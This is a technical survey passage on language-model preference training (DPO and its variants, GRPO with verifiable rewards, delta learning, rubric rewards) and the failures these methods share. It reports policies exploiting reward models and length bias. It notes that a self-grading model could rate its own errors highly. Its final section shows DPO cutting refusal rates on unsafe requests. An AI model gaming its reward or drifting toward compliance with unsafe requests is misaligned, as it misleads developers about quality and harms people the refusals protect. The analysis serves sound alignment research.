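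### Pairwise and pointwise losses

*The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur* (Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues, 2025) compared fewer losses but tuned each one, trying at least six values of β and four learning rates. It divided eight losses into two groups. DPO, IPO, SimPO and ORPO are pairwise, meaning they depend on the gap between the scores of the chosen and rejected responses. APO-Zero, NCA, Cal-DPO and ASFT are pointwise, meaning they raise the score of the chosen response and lower that of the rejected one separately. KTO also scores responses one at a time, but it was not among the eight.

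The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B on UltraFeedback and tested it on ArenaHard, a set of difficult prompts with a language model as the judge. The pairwise losses scored between 19.0 and 21.5 and the pointwise ones between 13.5 and 17.3, while the supervised model scored 2.6. If the grouping were irrelevant, the chance of every pairwise loss outscoring every pointwise one would be 1 in 70. Every pairwise loss also outscored every pointwise one on Mistral 7B.

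The 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 did not show this difference consistently, and on Reddit summaries the models trained with each of the eight losses won between 87% and 93% of comparisons. Gorbatovski and colleagues suggest that pointwise losses use some of the model's capacity to move both scores for pairs it already ranks correctly. On an easy task the model would have more capacity than it needs, and on a very hard one neither kind of loss would work well, so the difference would appear only on tasks of intermediate difficulty. They support this hypothesis with small constructed experiments and apply it only to training on fixed data.

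Their results also show how easily a comparison can mislead. ORPO was designed to replace the separate supervised stage. Used that way, it scored 14.8% on AlpacaEval 2, but after a separate supervised stage its preference term alone reached 24.1%, slightly above DPO's 23.4%. In a similar test, adding and tuning a β parameter raised ASFT's score by another 8 points, more than the gap between many published methods. SimPO, the worst of Li's 20 losses, had the highest ArenaHard score of all eight on Mistral 7B after tuning. Cal-DPO, a pointwise loss, scored above DPO in Li's experiment and below it here. The two experiments used different models, data and settings, so it's unclear which of these explains the conflicting results.

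### One loss on several datasets

The reverse experiment keeps DPO fixed and changes the data. Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *When Data Is the Algorithm*, trained eight supervised models with DPO on five public datasets and averaged their scores over 14 benchmarks. These are the results for two of the models:

| Preference data | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| None (supervised model) | 50.1 | 56.6 |
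| Code-Preference-Pairs | 50.2 | 58.1 |
| HelpSteer | 50.4 | 57.0 |
| UltraFeedback | 51.4 | 58.4 |
| ORPO mix, a collection named after the method | 52.1 | 58.5 |
| Tülu 3's preference data | 54.0 | 59.6 |
| UltraMix, a selection from all five | 56.0 | 62.1 |

Scores on some skills changed more than the averages did. Code-Preference-Pairs raised Llama's score on the programming benchmark HumanEval from 57.9 to 70.7, but lowered its score on the science questions of ARC-Challenge from 55.0 to 45.1.

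Of the five original datasets, Tülu 3's gave the best result on all eight models, which ranged from about 1 to 8 billion parameters. No loss function has shown such a consistent lead. But the Tülu 3 data is much larger than some of the others and overlaps substantially with UltraFeedback, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the data's quality from that of its quantity.

Djuhera and colleagues also used an independent reward model to check which response in each pair was better. In four of the five datasets, its ranking matched the label for only 70 to 80% of pairs. The researchers regard the other pairs as possibly misordered. But reward models are often wrong, and InstructGPT's labelers agreed with one another only about 73% of the time, so some of the mismatches will be reward model errors or real differences of opinion.

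Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient-Aligned Pair Selection for Personalized Preference Optimization*, worked out how a small DPO step changes the quality of a model's responses. At the start of training, the expected change is roughly proportional to the quality of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one, so a pair that labels the worse response as chosen makes the model worse. The result assumes that the updates for the two responses barely interfere with each other.

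Djuhera and colleagues built UltraMix by keeping pairs with well-written prompts and labels that matched the reward model's ranking. It beat Tülu 3's data on all eight models with 30% fewer pairs. But they adjusted the selection twice after seeing where an earlier version did badly on the benchmarks, so part of the gain may not carry over to other tests. Filtering every dataset through the same reward model also favors pairs that match that model's preferences.

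### Is the loss a minor choice?

For a developer who is choosing among pairwise losses and has time to tune them, the choice often matters little. On Llama 3.1 8B, the four pairwise losses that Gorbatovski and colleagues tested ended up within 2.5 points of one another on ArenaHard, and informal comparisons in December 2023 had also found DPO and IPO about equal. In other results the loss did matter: two pairwise losses differed by 6.4 points on ArenaHard with Mistral 7B, pairwise and pointwise losses differed at 7 and 8 billion parameters, KTO beat DPO on GSM8K in experiments by KTO's developers, and Li's rankings changed with scale. Unequal tuning could explain some of these differences, but Gorbatovski and colleagues had tuned every loss, so at least part of the loss's effect seems to depend on the model and the task.

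The claim that data matters more than the loss also needs qualifying. Switching between UltraFeedback and Chatbot Arena changes the prompts, responses and judges, while switching between DPO and IPO changes only the shape of the loss curve, so the larger effect of data is unsurprising. The finding is still useful to developers, because better datasets were available to anyone and no new loss has improved performance on general tasks as consistently. PPO's advantage is also smaller than the effect of data in Ivison and colleagues' experiments, but it is consistent. It was largest in programming, where Xu and colleagues could check the answers.

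Methods with similar average scores can still produce quite different models. Ivison and colleagues trained models on the Nectar data with DPO and PPO, and these averaged 58.4 and 58.7 respectively. But the DPO model scored higher in truthfulness (68.1 versus 60.1) and lower in coding (39.0 versus 45.6).

Even models with the same score on a benchmark may have solved different problems. At half a billion parameters, Li's supervised and DPO models each solved 448 of the 1,319 GSM8K problems. They would share about 152 solved problems if their successes were independent, and all 448 if they behaved identically. Li compares only the totals, which would be the same either way.

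## 2025 and 2026: preference training beside verifiable rewards

The final stage of Ai2's training for Tülu 3 had used verifiable rewards, which a program computes by checking an answer against a known solution or running code against tests. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek built most of a pipeline around them. For R1-Zero, one of the two models in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), it started with a pretrained model, skipped supervised fine-tuning, and used only reinforcement learning on math, programming and logic problems. The model's accuracy on AIME 2024, a set of American competition problems, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during this training.

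### One GRPO update

DeepSeek used GRPO, which is a version of PPO without the value model. One update of R1-Zero went roughly as follows:

1. The model wrote 16 answers to each of 32 problems.
2. A program rewarded each answer for being correct and, with equal weight, for keeping to the required format.
3. DeepSeek subtracted the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divided by the group's standard deviation. The result is the answer's advantage, A = (r − mean) / std.
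4. The update raised the probability of answers with a positive advantage and lowered that of the others, subject to a clip ratio and a KL penalty.

Take a group of four answers to one problem, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If one answer is correct, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so the correct answer has an advantage of 0.75/0.43, or 1.73, and each wrong one has −0.58. Other groups of four work out like this:

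| Correct answers | Advantage of a correct answer | Advantage of a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | 1.73 | −0.58 |
| 2 | 1 | −1 |
| 3 | 0.58 | −1.73 |
| 4 | 0 | – |

A rare success therefore counts for more than a common one. A format reward that all four answers earn makes no difference, because it raises each answer's score and the average by the same amount. *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) notes that the model learns nothing from a group whose answers are all correct or all wrong. The paper set such groups aside and updated the model only after collecting enough useful ones.

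The group average replaces PPO's value model, which predicted how much reward to expect. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), Lambert's textbook, says this reduces the copies of the language model from three to two, the policy and the reference model. When a program checks the answers, GRPO needs no reward model either, so it uses half as many models as the PPO pipeline of 2022. GRPO compensates by sampling more answers. R1-Zero's 10,400 updates used about 5.3 million answers, roughly 20 times as many as InstructGPT's PPO run.

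DeepSeek also loosened the limits on how far training could change the model. It set the KL coefficient to 0.001 and replaced the reference model with the current model every 400 steps, so the penalty slowed the model's changes but didn't keep it close to its starting point. In the first reinforcement learning stage of R1, the second model, the clip ratio was 10, which lets an answer's probability grow elevenfold before the incentive to raise it disappears. OpenAI's limit was an increase of about 20% per token.

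### What verifiable rewards replace

R1-Zero changed all five parts in which pipelines can differ, except for the general form of the prompts. It used a new optimizer. It had no Bradley-Terry model because it didn't need to infer a score from choices. The feedback was a mark on a single answer, as in KTO, but a program gave the mark instead of a person or language model. The responses all came from the model in training, which started from a pretrained model instead of a supervised fine-tuned one.

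GRPO differs less from DPO in the update itself. In a group of two with one correct answer, the advantages are 1 and −1, and the first step raises log π of the correct answer and lowers log π of the wrong one by the same amount. DPO's gradient on the same two texts has the same direction, but DPO also applies a weight that shrinks as the model learns the pair, whereas GRPO samples new answers.

GRPO and verifiable rewards are also separate choices. DeepSeek had used GRPO for several earlier models, and the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) credits it with aligning the model more closely with human preferences. *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025) describes GRPO with a reward model supplying the scores. By contrast, *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) reports that Ai2 trained its OLMo 2 models of 7 and 13 billion parameters with supervised fine-tuning, then DPO, then PPO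 with verifiable rewards, and switched to GRPO only for the 32-billion-parameter model.

Verifiable rewards require answers that can be checked. R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and mixed English with Chinese, and the model was weak at writing and open-ended questions. For R1, DeepSeek therefore added two supervised stages and a second round of reinforcement learning that included general requests. A program can't check whether a reply to these is helpful, so DeepSeek trained a reward model on 66,000 preference pairs. It used DeepSeek-V3 to judge each pair four times with the responses in random order, kept only pairs with a clear difference in score, and balanced the lengths of chosen and rejected responses. The loss was pairwise, presumably Bradley-Terry or something similar.

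The model that popularized verifiable rewards still depended on preference pairs with AI feedback. But DeepSeek did not use neural reward models for reasoning, because the policy learned to exploit them in long runs. It used preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps, because training on them for longer risked over-optimization.

### Where DPO remained

Several developers kept DPO as a middle stage. Lambert lists four models from the second half of 2025. *Research in the Wild* (Geng and Lambert, 2026), a set of slides on taking research into production, adds details on the data for two of them.

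| | Loss | Source of the pairs | Place in the pipeline |
|---|---|---|---|
| **SmolLM3** (Hugging Face, July) | DPO | Reasoning traces, in a setup similar to Olmo 3's | After supervised fine-tuning |
| **Olmo 3** (Ai2, November) | DPO | A large and a small Qwen3 model, plus judged responses from a pool with weak models in it | Between supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning |
| **LFM2** (Liquid AI, November) | Length-normalized DPO | Semi-online data | Before a final stage with verifiable rewards |
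| **Nemotron 3** (NVIDIA, December) | DPO plus binary classifier optimization | Responses scored by a generative reward model | A single offline stage |

LFM2 uses the same kind of loss as Tülu 3. With semi-online data, the developer refreshes the responses from time to time, a compromise between using a fixed dataset and sampling constantly as PPO does. Nemotron 3's labels come from a generative reward model, which is a language model that writes out an evaluation instead of only returning a number.

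Binary classifier optimization, the second half of Nemotron 3's loss, treats the two responses separately. In its standard form, with r̂ for the implicit reward and δ for a running average of implicit rewards, it is:

loss = −log σ(r̂(x, y_w) − δ) − log σ(δ − r̂(x, y_l))

DPO only trains the model to score the chosen response above the rejected one. This loss also trains it to score the chosen response above δ and the rejected one below δ. If δ is −0.05, the earlier pair, with implicit rewards of 0.2 and −0.3, gives a loss term of 0.58 for each response. NVIDIA calls the combination mixed preference optimization.

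*Olmo 3* (2025) describes a preference training stage for both main versions of the model, one that reasons at length before answering and one that answers directly. Ai2 named the reasoning version's stage after delta learning, a method based on a different view of what a preference pair has to contain.

### Delta learning

Most open recipes since Zephyr had relied on strong models to write and pick the chosen responses. Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, argued that the difference between the chosen and rejected responses can be enough to improve a model, even if it could already write something better than either.

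The researchers first tested this by counting bold section headings. A 3-billion-parameter Llama model wrote an average of 5.9 per response. Fine-tuning it to imitate responses with three headings reduced the average to 4.4. When they instead used DPO on pairs whose chosen response had three headings and whose rejected response had two, the average rose to 81.1, and the model turned nearly every word into a heading. Reversing the pairs lowered the average to 1.1, and using pairs with three headings in both responses hardly changed it. The model had learned from the pairs whether to use more or fewer headings, and it took the change far beyond anything in the data. The researchers wanted this effect, but it is also a good example of over-optimization.

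They then removed the judge from the Tülu 3 recipe. They kept Ai2's supervised 8-billion-parameter model and its 271,000 prompts, had one small model write every chosen response, and had the next-smaller model in the same family write every rejected one. Nobody compared the responses. Generating the data this way took about 6% of the original computation and saved roughly $10,000 in GPT-4o annotation. The scores below are averages over 11 benchmarks:

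| Preference data | Score of the model that wrote the chosen responses | Score after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| None (supervised model) | – | 57.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 45.8 | 59.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 55.5 | 61.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | 57.5 | 63.4 |
| Tülu 3's data, ranked by GPT-4o | Various, mostly much larger models | 63.0 |

The lead of 0.4 over Tülu 3's data is too small to mean much, but matching that data is remarkable given the cost. The Llama pairs show most clearly that the gain didn't come from imitation. The supervised model solved 76.0% of GSM8K's problems, and the two Llama models solved 75.7% and 44.4%. According to Geng and Lambert's slides, fine-tuning on the better Llama's responses lowered the supervised model's score to 70.3%, while DPO on the pairs raised it to 81.5%.

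The Qwen result is a little less clear than the average suggests. Qwen 2.5 3B was no stronger than the supervised model overall, but it scored 63.1 on the MATH benchmark against the student's initial 31.2. The student's rise to 42.6 on MATH may therefore be ordinary learning from a better teacher. The student did overtake Qwen elsewhere, ending at 36.1 on AlpacaEval 2, twice Qwen's score.

Model size was a decent substitute for a judge. GPT-4o's labels matched the size rule on 80.5% of the Qwen pairs, and training on them gave a score of 62.9, compared with 63.4 for the size rule. OLMo 2 7B scored 55.0 when trained on pairs from the same Qwen models and 54.8 when trained on Ai2's own preference data.

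Geng and colleagues tested how large the difference has to be by forming all 21 pairings of seven Qwen 2.5 models, from 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. GPT-4o rated samples of each model's responses from 1 to 5. Results improved as the gap between the two models' average ratings grew to about 0.55, then leveled off. Making the chosen responses better than the student's own brought little further benefit. Two pairings, the 72-billion-parameter model with the 32-billion and with the 14-billion, made the student worse. In both, DPO lowered the probability of the chosen responses as well as the rejected ones. The researchers suspect that this is particularly harmful when both responses are much better than what the student writes, because training then suppresses good behavior. They leave open which other properties of a pair matter.

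They also proved a version of the claim for a much simpler student, a logistic regression with weights θ that answers yes or no to an input x. For a label y and a predicted probability p, the gradient of the log likelihood is (y − p)x. Preferring one teacher's label y_c to another's label y_r gives the difference of two such gradients:

(y_c − p)x − (y_r − p)x = (y_c − y_r)x

The student's prediction cancels out, and only inputs on which the teachers disagree have any effect. On average, the step points in the direction from the weaker teacher's weights to the stronger one's, which is partly toward the true weights, however bad both teachers are. A student that is right 80% of the time can therefore learn from teachers that are right 67% and 60% of the time.

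The rest of the movement is noise from the teachers' mistakes. The proof requires that training stop before this noise builds up. It also requires that the noise not line up too closely with the student's own mistakes. That is likely for randomly chosen teachers with many weights, but language models trained on much the same text are hardly chosen at random. The cancellation also means that a mistake both teachers make produces no update, so delta learning cannot correct it.

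### A preference formula without preferences

Delta learning uses the DPO loss, which Rafailov and colleagues derived from a formula for how people choose. But nobody chooses between the responses in delta learning's pairs; a response is labeled "chosen" only because the larger model wrote it.

Oddly, the Bradley-Terry formula may describe such data better than it describes human judgments, because pairs sampled from two separate models meet Pukdee and colleagues' condition for the formula to hold. The best-fitting score of a response then depends only on the ratio of its probabilities under the two models, and DPO's optimum is:

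π*(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) · (π_large(y | x) / π_small(y | x))^(1/β)

If the larger model is twice as likely as the smaller one to write a response, the optimum at β = 0.1 makes that response about 1,000 times more probable relative to one that both models write equally often. The score measures how much more typical a response is of the larger model than of the smaller one, so it can reflect better arithmetic or just a habit of writing longer answers. Human or AI preferences may still influence the score indirectly, because Alibaba had trained its Qwen 2.5 models with DPO and a reward model.

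Ai2 encountered some of this when it applied the method to Olmo 3. Lambert's example of a pairing is a response from Qwen3 32B preferred over one from Qwen3 0.6B. Geng and Lambert report that models introduced themselves with sentences such as "My name is ChatGPT", or gave their name as DeepSeek or Qwen. Some models did better on hallucination tests but seemed to hallucinate more in use, and the slides also mention length bias as a cause of trouble. The wrong names are a minor defect that a developer can filter out, but they show that the training data passed on more than skill. Other traits of a teacher model are harder to spot because they don't identify their source.

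The slides also warn against judging the stages one at a time. One model scored lower than another after supervised fine-tuning but far higher after DPO, so the best model before DPO may be the wrong one to continue with.

### Lambert's verdict on DPO

In his 2026 lecture, Lambert asks why DPO comes up so rarely at the frontier when it is so simple and has worked for so many models. He answers that DPO can produce a solid model but not the best one. He thinks it works well in recipes like Olmo's, which combine training data from many teacher models, and may help less in cleaner recipes. He also thinks most large laboratories have the engineers to use other methods that produce models that perform better.

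Lambert presents these as hypotheses, and no experiment has tested them at frontier scale. But he has worked on several DPO models, so he has little reason to understate the method's merits. His view also fits the smaller comparisons, in which PPO usually did somewhat better than DPO but cost much more to run.

### How developers scored open-ended answers in 2026

DeepSeek's next major pipeline, as described in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), includes no DPO or other stage that trains on preference pairs. The paper covers a family of models with up to 1.6 trillion parameters. DeepSeek first trained separate specialists for domains such as math and coding, each with supervised fine-tuning followed by GRPO, and then combined more than ten of them into one model.

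For answers that a program can't check, DeepSeek also abandoned the kind of reward model it had used for R1. It wrote rubrics, which are lists of criteria for a good answer, and had a generative reward model apply them. The model being trained also served as this reward model, so it learned to answer and to grade at the same time. DeepSeek reports that this needed only a small, diverse set of human annotations. It calls the scoring highly robust, but its description of the method gives no figures for that. A model that grades its own answers could also learn to give its own mistakes high scores.

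*DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), a paper on training models to write research reports, explains how to turn a rubric into a reward for GRPO. A language model scores each criterion from 0 to 4, and the rubric reward is the average of these scores, weighted by importance and rescaled to run from 0 to 1. If three criteria with weights of 3, 2 and 1 receive scores of 4, 2 and 0, the rubric reward is (3 × 1 + 2 × 0.5 + 1 × 0) / 6, or 0.67. This makes up half of the total reward, and format, citations and use of the search tool make up the rest. No step compares two reports or assumes anything about how people choose. The reward still depends on someone's choice of criteria and weights, and on a language model's subjective judgment of whether a report meets them.

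The Chinese company Z.ai trained GLM-5 on general requests with a combination of fixed rules, trained outcome reward models and generative reward models. *GLM-5* (2026) reports that rules are precise but cover little, that outcome reward models give steady scores but are easier to exploit, and that generative reward models are harder to exploit but give less consistent scores. For Kimi K2, a 2025 model from Moonshot AI, *Read on Kimi-K2* (2025) describes verifiable rewards for math, code and logic puzzles, alongside a rubric reward based on the model's critique of its own answers.

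### A new common recipe

Xiaomi had already introduced the method DeepSeek used to merge its specialists, under the name multi-teacher on-policy distillation, in the *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026). Xiaomi used the same three stages for MiMo-V2.5-Pro: supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning for one specialist per domain, then distillation of all the specialists into one student. In June, *MOPD* (2026) presented the method as a general way to combine skills that reinforcement learning had improved separately.

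In on-policy distillation, the student model writes a response and a teacher model computes the probability it would have given each token. GLM-5's training ends with a version in which the teachers are the model's own checkpoints from earlier stages, because each new stage had eroded skills from the previous ones. The advantage of a token is log(π_teacher / π_student). If the student gave a token a probability of 20% and the teacher gave it 60%, the advantage is log 3, or about 1.1, and the update makes the token more probable. DeepSeek compares the two models' distributions over the whole vocabulary at each position, which it found more stable than comparing only the probabilities of the token the student wrote.

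Three developers thus described similar final stages of post-training within about half a year, each following reinforcement learning that relied heavily on separate domains or objectives. This looks more like a common approach than diversification, at least among the Chinese companies that publish such details. They need not have copied one another, since DeepSeek credits the distillation method to research from 2024 and 2025.

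The rewards in this recipe are more varied than the labels used in 2023. Two companies can use the same verifiable reward without giving their models a shared bias, because a correct solution is correct at both. For open-ended requests, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI used their own models to grade responses, whereas Zephyr, Tülu 2 and Starling had all depended on GPT-4. These newer graders may still favor similar responses.

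GLM-5's developers noticed another kind of narrowing, in which models that learned only from model-written responses drifted toward a wordy, formulaic style that readers recognize as a model's. To counter this, they put responses by human experts back into the training data as examples of style.

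## Which failures the methods share, and whether developers' models fail together

Benchmark averages cannot show how DPO changed the ways models fail, so one has to examine the failures themselves and then check whether models from different developers fail on the same inputs.

### Longer answers mistaken for better ones

The chosen response in preference datasets is usually the longer one, according to earlier work cited in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*. Any method that fits such data can teach a model to write longer responses, whether or not the extra text helps.

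If two responses differ only in length and the longer one wins 60% of comparisons, the optimum that PPO and DPO share multiplies the odds of the longer response by about 58 at β = 0.1. IPO's optimum multiplies them by only 2.7, so it exaggerates the bias much less, but in the same direction. All three methods learn the bias from the preference data, and the loss determines how much training amplifies it.

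In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) describe earlier experiments in which DPO kept making responses longer throughout training, even after their quality stopped improving. They also measured how well response length explained a model's implicit reward. Length explained more of the reward in a Pythia model with 1 billion parameters than in models with 2.8 and 6.9 billion, and more when the model had to stay close to its reference model. They suggest that a model with little capacity, or little freedom to depart from its reference model, relies on the simplest features of the data.

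The evidence of length bias in PPO is less direct. Raheja and Pochhi say that all the methods suffer from it, and attribute it to a biased reward model combined with weak regularization. DeepSeek evidently expected the problem in its reward model for R1, since it balanced the lengths of chosen and rejected responses before training.

Penalizing length does not remove the wider problem, because length is only one of the features that training can exploit. When Rafailov and colleagues added a length penalty to DPO on the 2.8-billion-parameter model, the model won more comparisons after correcting for length. But its quality still fell when it moved too far from the reference model, perhaps even more than without the penalty.

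### Over-optimization without a reward model

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton at OpenAI studied over-optimization of explicit reward models. Collecting human judgments throughout training would have cost too much, so they used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of people. They trained a second reward model, the proxy, on the gold model's labels, then optimized against the proxy and recorded how the gold score changed.

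With d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the gain in gold score under reinforcement learning follows:

R(d) = d(a − b log d)

The constants a and b depend on the size of the reward model and its dataset. The gain peaks at d = e^(a/b − 1) and falls back to zero at d = e^(a/b). Because d is the square root of the KL divergence, the peak comes at about 14% of the KL divergence at which the gain returns to zero.

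The same pattern appears with DPO, even though it has no proxy model to exploit. In 2024, Rafailov and colleagues trained three sizes of Pythia to summarize Reddit posts with DPO, IPO and SLiC, using seven values of β for each. GPT-4 compared the results with the dataset's own summaries. Under all three losses, the win rate rose and then fell as models moved further from the reference. With the loosest constraints, the win rate peaked a quarter of the way through the first pass over the data.

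The 1-billion-parameter model deteriorated almost immediately. The 6.9-billion-parameter model trained with IPO showed little or no deterioration, which supports Azar and colleagues' argument for a finite target. Some of IPO's advantage may come from the scale of β, since the same value constrains the model more tightly under IPO than under DPO. Tang and colleagues had found no such advantage when they compared each loss at its best setting.

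Gao and colleagues' formula fit the win rates with about half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. But a quadratic in the square root of the divergence fit about as well, so the results support a shared rise and fall in win rates rather than this particular formula.

A developer who watches only the training statistics, without sampling responses and judging them, could easily miss the decline. Within each model size, neither the loss nor the share of pairs that the implicit reward ranked correctly had a clear relationship with the win rate. GPT-4 was the judge throughout the main comparison. The largest model tested had 6.9 billion parameters, so the experiments don't show how severe the problem is in larger models.

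### Pooling people who disagree

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects a verdict but is missing from the reward model's input. Two examples are the labeler's identity and the labeler's task. In Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset, some comparisons are about helpfulness and others about harmlessness, but when a reward model is trained on the combined data, its input doesn't include which one each comparison is about.

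Their main example is a chatbot that helps students apply to college. Its developer asks users whether they want to read about the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students. Most users come from high-income families and prefer other content, so training makes the chatbot mention the grant less often. The change is a small benefit to most users but a serious loss to those who need the money.

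For example, suppose 80% of users have high incomes, and information about the grant is worth nothing to them while other content is worth 0.1. For the remaining 20%, the grant information is worth 1 and the other content is worth nothing. The grant information then has an average value of 0.2, compared with 0.08 for the other content. But if everyone chooses what is worth more to them, the other content wins 80% of comparisons and gets the higher Bradley-Terry score.

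When all pairs are equally common, Bradley-Terry ranks responses by their average win rate, as IPO does. Voting theorists call this rule the Borda count. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that Bradley-Terry still follows it when hidden context affects the verdicts, given unlimited data and an unrestricted scoring function.

*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) stresses that this rule can fail to give the highest score to a response that a majority prefers to every alternative. Suppose 55% of people rank three responses A, B, C, and 45% rank them B, C, A. A beats each of the others 55% of the time. B beats A only 45% of the time but always beats C, so its average win rate is 72.5% and it gets the highest score.

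The rule also gives labelers a reason to lie. If the 55% claim to prefer C to B, B's average win rate falls to 45% and C's is 50%, so A wins with 55%. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that this incentive makes trained models vulnerable to strategic labeling.

Their remedy is to estimate a distribution of possible scores for each response instead of a single number. On Anthropic's data, these distributions showed where helpfulness and harmlessness conflicted. Penalizing uncertain scores also made the reward model much less likely to prefer answers to jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get around a model's safety training.

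Researchers have also adapted DPO for cases where people's preferences differ. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) describes one variant that learns several types of preference and picks the policy with the smallest worst-case regret across groups, and another that minimizes the loss of the group that fares worst. But pairwise comparisons alone cannot identify hidden groups, so such methods need further information about who is judging or more than two responses per comparison.

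### How much pooling can cost

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, worked out how badly pooled preferences can serve the average user. They assume that each response has a utility between 0 and 1 for each user. A user compares two responses according to a personal Bradley-Terry model:

P(the user prefers x to y) = σ(κ(u(x) − u(y)))

The number κ sets how reliably users choose what is better for them. (The paper calls it β, but this report uses β for the strength of the KL penalty.) A method's distortion is the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average utility to the average utility the method achieves. A distortion of 2 means that users may get only half the average utility they could have had, even with unlimited comparisons.

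If each user supplies one comparison and there are many possible responses, no method can guarantee a distortion below:

(κ/2) · (1 + e^(−κ)) / (1 − e^(−κ))

Without a limit on how far the policy may move, the upper bound for reward modeling and DPO is the square of this number:

| κ | Chance that a user picks a response worth 1 over one worth 0 | Lowest distortion any method can guarantee | Upper bound for reward modeling and DPO |
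|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 | 25.0 |

In the Pell Grant example with κ = 5, low-income users pick the grant information 99.3% of the time, while high-income users, who care less, pick the alternative 62% of the time. Overall, each response wins almost exactly half the comparisons. If the chatbot could also give many other answers worth the same as the alternative, every comparison in the data would look like a coin toss. No method could then tell which answer is worth 2.5 times as much as the others, so some loss is unavoidable.

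Gölz and colleagues proved that Nash learning achieves the lowest possible distortion, with or without a KL constraint. For large κ, reward modeling and DPO have at least about twice that distortion in the worst case. With a KL constraint, their distortion can grow exponentially in κ.

Consider three responses, again with κ = 5. For 97% of users, response a is worth 0.2, b is worth 0 and c is worth 1. For the other 3%, b is worth 1 and the others are worth 0. The average utility of a is 0.194 and that of b is 0.03, and people choose a over b 71% of the time. But suppose c appears in the data about 150 times as often as either of the others, so most comparisons involving a or b are against c. b beats c 3.6% of the time, and a beats c 3.2% of the time. Bradley-Terry fits these common comparisons more closely than the rare ones between a and b, and gives b the higher score.

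This matters only when the reference model almost never writes c. The KL constraint then leaves a choice between a and b, and training settles on b, which gives the average user less than a sixth of what a would have provided. Nash learning picks a because it uses the direct comparisons between a and b.

The example requires a dataset full of responses that the reference model rarely writes. Developers who train on other models' responses may create such a mismatch, although their data is unlikely to be this unfavorable. Gölz and colleagues leave open how large the distortion can be when the data comes from the reference model. They also analyze one prompt at a time, so their results don't cover what a model learns from similar prompts.

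In their setup, DPO and reward modeling followed by PPO have exactly the same distortion. This failure comes from the preference model and the choice of comparisons, so a new optimizer cannot remove it.

### Likelihood displacement in DPO

NVIDIA had seen DPO lower the probability of chosen responses as well as rejected ones. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call the drop for chosen responses "likelihood displacement" and study where the lost probability goes.

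The researchers began with the simplest case, in which a prompt contained a statement and the model had to agree or disagree in one token. After supervised fine-tuning on the chosen tokens, they ran DPO on a single prompt. Training OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never" lowered the probability of "No" from 0.85 to as little as 0.01, on average over ten runs with different prompts, and made "Yes" more likely. Training Llama 3 8B to prefer "Sure" to "Yes" lowered the probability of "Sure" from 0.98 to 0.39 and made tokens such as "No" and "Never" more likely.

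This can happen, for example, when DPO trains a model to prefer "No" to "Never". On an invented scale of agreement, "Never" is at −2, "No" at −1 and "Yes" at +1. If training changes only the model's internal state, DPO moves that state in the direction of the chosen token's position minus the rejected token's, which is −1 − (−2) = +1. Each token's score before normalization then changes in proportion to its position, so "Never" falls by 2, "No" falls by 1 and "Yes" rises by 1. The DPO loss falls because "No" has gained on "Never", but "Yes" has gained on both.

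Real models represent tokens with vectors of many dimensions, but the mechanism is similar. What the two tokens have in common cancels out, and what remains can point toward something quite different from the chosen token. Razin and colleagues extended the analysis to whole responses and derived a measure of how similar a model's representations of them are. With H for the sum of the model's internal vectors along a response, the measure is:

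CHES = H_w · H_l − ‖H_w‖²

A higher score means the pair is more likely to cause displacement. They tested this by running DPO on groups of 512 UltraFeedback pairs with different scores. Chosen responses lost more probability as the scores rose, and gained probability when the scores were low. The edit distance between the two responses did not predict displacement.

Displacement is not always harmful. Developers often fine-tune the reference model on the chosen responses first, so these responses resemble its own outputs. Rafailov and colleagues explain that the average log ratio of such responses is then roughly the negative of a KL divergence, so it must fall whenever the model moves away from its reference. In their experiments, win rates initially improved as the chosen responses became less probable.

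But Razin and colleagues found serious harm when they used DPO to train models to refuse unsafe requests. They sampled two responses per prompt from each model and preferred refusals to other answers. The models already refused most requests, so both responses were refusals in over 70% of the pairs, and a reward model picked the better one in those cases.

On the training prompts, the refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama 3 8B Instruct and from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT. The rates on held-out prompts fell by similar amounts. Training had moved probability away from both refusals and toward compliance.

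Adding a supervised loss on the chosen response, as Meta and NVIDIA did, prevented the drop. Keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores raised refusal rates more. DPO on human-labeled responses from a more varied group of models also avoided the problem.

Raheja and Pochhi attribute displacement to the limits of offline data. That explanation needs qualifying, because the pairs in the refusal experiment came from the model itself. But the pairs stayed fixed during training, so nothing penalized the model when it started to comply. PPO would have sampled compliant answers, and a reasonably accurate reward model would have scored them low. The failure is therefore much less likely under PPO, though the refusal experiment did not include a PPO run to confirm this.

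Switching to another offline loss may not prevent displacement. Razin and colleagues found a similar effect with IPO, and their theory also covers SLiC. They leave open whether displacement affects KTO.

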